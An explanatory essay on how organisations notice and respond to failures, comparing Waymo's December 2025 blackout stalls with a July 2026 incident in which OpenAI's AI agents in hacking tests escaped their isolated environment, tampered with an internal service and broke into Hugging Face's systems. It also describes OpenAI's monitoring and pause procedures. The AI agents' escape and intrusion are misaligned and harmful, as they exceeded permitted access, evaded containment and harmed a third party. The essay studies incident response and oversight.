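Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves and contact remote staff when they need advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these operators answer specific requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and that the car can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio works as long as few cars need help at once.

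On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that the cars had detected dark lights from noon and had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service.

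A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. If operators can answer 80 requests a minute and 84 arrive, the backlog grows by four a minute. After 40 minutes, 160 cars are waiting and each new request waits two minutes for an answer. After 55 minutes, the wait is almost three minutes. In practice, a waiting car sends no new requests, which eventually limits the backlog, but by then the waiting cars are standing at intersections.

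Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but between noon and 11 p.m. the fleet also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the others, someone had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

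People outside Waymo who tried to intervene also had to wait. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for first responders. City dispatchers called the line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), describes the consequences: Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

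Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can now also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for help. The second change seems more valuable. On 20 December, the alert would have gone off at about 5 p.m., when the queue was already forming, whereas staff could have marked the area hours earlier.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face intrusion

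In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal hacking tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's subsequent technical report includes enough dates to reconstruct what its staff knew.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents using the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
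| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual network activity | Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | An internal service fails, and responders find that someone has tampered with it | They open a security incident, take the service offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing that leads to a response, while the intrusion takes place | |
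| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool raises another alert | At 17:37, responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence connects the agents to the break-in | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the tests from restarting |

The tests stopped six days too late to help Hugging Face, which had already begun its own response. Stopping them still mattered for OpenAI, because the agents were gaining more access to its internal systems during the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops.

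The stop also did not take full effect immediately. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

### How long each step took

The table compares the delays in all the cases. Where the organisation gives no date for the first sign, the table uses the day the fault began. Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, so the table lists the 29 August spike in complaints as the first notice.

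| Case | First sign | First notice | Correct diagnosis | Effective action | Sign to notice | Notice to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Before 24 April (testers' doubts) | 27 April | 27 April for the behaviour, later for its causes | Late on 27 April | Over 3 days | Hours |
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August | 29 August | By 4 September | 4 September | 24 days | 6 days |
| Claude: wrong characters | 25 August | 29 August | By 2 September | 2 September | 4 days | 4 days |
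| Claude: discarded words | 25–26 August | 29 August | 4–12 September | 4–12 September | 3–4 days | 6–14 days |
| Waymo | 12:00 | About 17:00 | By 17:55 | 17:55 | 5 hours | 55 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents | About 26 May | About 26 May | 19–20 July | 19 July | None | 54 days |

Some entries are generous. Waymo reports when requests surged, not when somebody realised what was happening, and suspending the service didn't immediately clear the streets. The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o had also noticed something before its release, but hadn't identified what it was.

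The case of OpenAI's agents stands out because a team noticed their unauthorised internet access almost as soon as it began. A better display would have saved little time in detecting it. The company then took 54 days to stop the work.

Stopping one test in May might not have prevented the intrusion, which came from other tests. But it would have given OpenAI more than six weeks to investigate why its agents were looking for a way out. The model mainly responsible for the intrusion was also still in training around that time, and OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour.

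### Why the earlier signals didn't stop the tests

On 27 June, responders correctly traced the alert to a hacking test. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff then advised against stopping. A plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so staff may have taken the alert for one of the benign triggers that security analysts often see. But tracing the alert to the test didn't establish that the activity had stayed within the test's limits.

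After the failure on 4 July, staff treated the case as a security problem. They closed the weaknesses they had found, reported one to the software's developer and resumed testing. This is a normal response to a break-in, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which were still trying to solve the same kinds of tasks. The agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at the time how significant the communication between agents was.

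The signals also reached different people. An internal team saw the agents' behaviour in May, on-call staff handled the alert in June, and incident responders dealt with the failed service in July. OpenAI concludes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. FirstEnergy's operators had a similar problem before the 2003 blackout, when several people each knew about one fault.

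It is less clear who had the authority to stop the work. The on-call staff "advised", which suggests that the decision was somebody else's, but the report does not specify whose. Responders could take a damaged service offline, as they did on 5 July, but it may not have been obvious who could end a research test because of how the agents behaved. OpenAI now plans to clarify who decides whether to pause or end such work, isolate systems or approve a restart. Clear authority over restarts would have mattered on 7 July, when the tests resumed before anyone had dealt with the agents' behaviour.

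As with the accidents, hindsight makes these signals look clearer than they were. OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some could have prompted an earlier response. The 27 June decision would look more reasonable if similar alerts in earlier hacking tests had turned out to be harmless.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

OpenAI has changed what happens after a warning. Its report describes the new procedure roughly as follows:

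1. Software monitors read models' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and look for signs of, for example, deception or attempts to get around safeguards.
2. When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI's goal is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
3. The most severe alerts page staff at any time of day or night, and those staff may end the experiment.
4. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a page was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
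5. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.

If notification and assessment each take the full half hour, the pause comes an hour after the monitor detects the problem. On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, so the rule could have saved about four and a half hours. An hour would still be too long for some failures, such as Knight Capital's, where the router did its damage in 45 minutes.

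The first half hour also begins only when a monitor finds a problem. The monitors rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which can leave out important influences, so a problem may continue for days before a monitor finds it.

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running, it would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This claim is untested. OpenAI built the system knowing what the agents had done, and finding that behavior in old records is easier than noticing an unfamiliar problem during live work. OpenAI also doesn't report how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged in the same weeks. It could test the claim by planting simulated escapes in ordinary test runs without warning the on-call staff, then counting the escapes the staff stop and the harmless runs they pause.

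Even if the claim is correct, paging staff a day earlier might not have prevented the intrusion. Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion.

Under the new rule, that decision would depend on what counts as a false alarm. The tool had detected real activity, so a strict reader would call the alert true and pause the test. Someone who thinks that hacking tests naturally look suspicious might call it false and carry on. OpenAI is developing definitions of behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Clear definitions could matter more than the 30-minute limit, since they would stop people from dismissing a true alert just because they know where it came from.

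### What changes when stopping is the default

In June, the test continued because nobody had a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new procedure, the teams pause a test unless they can justify continuing. Once the automatic system is in place, an unanswered page will also lead to a pause.

This makes the operator's job more like approving actions, where a lapse only causes a delay, but it may also have that role's weaknesses. Someone who has cleared thirty false alarms may clear the next alarm with little thought, as many Claude Code users seem to do with permission requests. OpenAI's standard that staff must be able to rule out a real problem conclusively should make this harder. It would help more if staff also had to write down why they cleared an alert, so that somebody could check the reason later.

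Automatic termination after an unanswered page doesn't help if the monitor itself fails, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did in 2003, because the monitor never sends the page. To cover that case, the tests would also have to stop whenever the monitor stops reporting that it is working.

This default causes false stops. Suppose staff get 40 pages a month, only one of them for a real problem, and can rule out a problem in 30 of the others within half an hour. They then pause the work for the remaining ten, including the real one. If each pause lasts six hours, they lose 60 hours a month, 54 of them to false alarms. The pauses are still worthwhile if letting the real problem continue would do more harm than losing 60 hours of testing, as a break-in at another company surely would. With ten times as many false pages and still one real problem, they would lose almost 550 hours a month, and managers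 would soon want fewer pauses.

The calculation leaves out any harm from the pause itself. Waymo's cars also stopped by default in uncertain situations, and on 20 December the stopped cars got in the way of an ambulance and fire engines. Interrupting a hacking test usually wastes only time and computing, so pausing by default is a good choice for OpenAI's tests, but not for every system. If an AI agent managed a hospital's oxygen supply, stopping could be the most dangerous option, so the agent would need a safe way to hand over control.

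Waymo responded to its false stops by making them rarer. It had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and its cars can now cross dark intersections "more decisively" when they have information about a power cut. This change may well be right, given the 7,000 successful crossings that day. But companies feel the disruption from every unnecessary stop and rarely see the accidents that stops prevent, so they may loosen a cautious default further than the evidence justifies.

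### What companies leave out of their own reports

A company that reports on its own incident chooses what to publish. In January, Waymo declined to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it released the number of stops and their times, but insisted that it could still keep such data confidential in future. Anthropic, too, says that it doesn't usually publish this much technical detail.

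Companies also have an interest in how their incident reports make them look. OpenAI stresses that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. This may be true, but the claim is based on preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran itself.

Outside evidence can confirm parts of a company's account. Hugging Face's own investigation found traces of OpenAI's systems, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI discovered. OpenAI also asked CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, and asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behaviour for a separate report. This evidence doesn't establish why on-call staff let the test continue in June, because only people at OpenAI know their reasons.

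Outsiders also make mistakes. SFCTA and KQED both wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled in San Francisco. Waymo's filing gives 1,593 as the number of stops, not cars, and only 829 of its cars were in the affected area at any point between noon and 11 p.m. The city has no complete count of its own, and it acknowledges in its filing that its records can't give a comprehensive view of how the cars affected emergency services.

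Companies' own reports, like accident reports, leave out the ordinary days when staff catch problems early or correctly dismiss harmless alerts. A US senator asked seven self-driving car companies about their remote staff in 2026, and none disclosed how often those staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's operators had ample capacity on a normal evening or were already close to their limit before the blackout.
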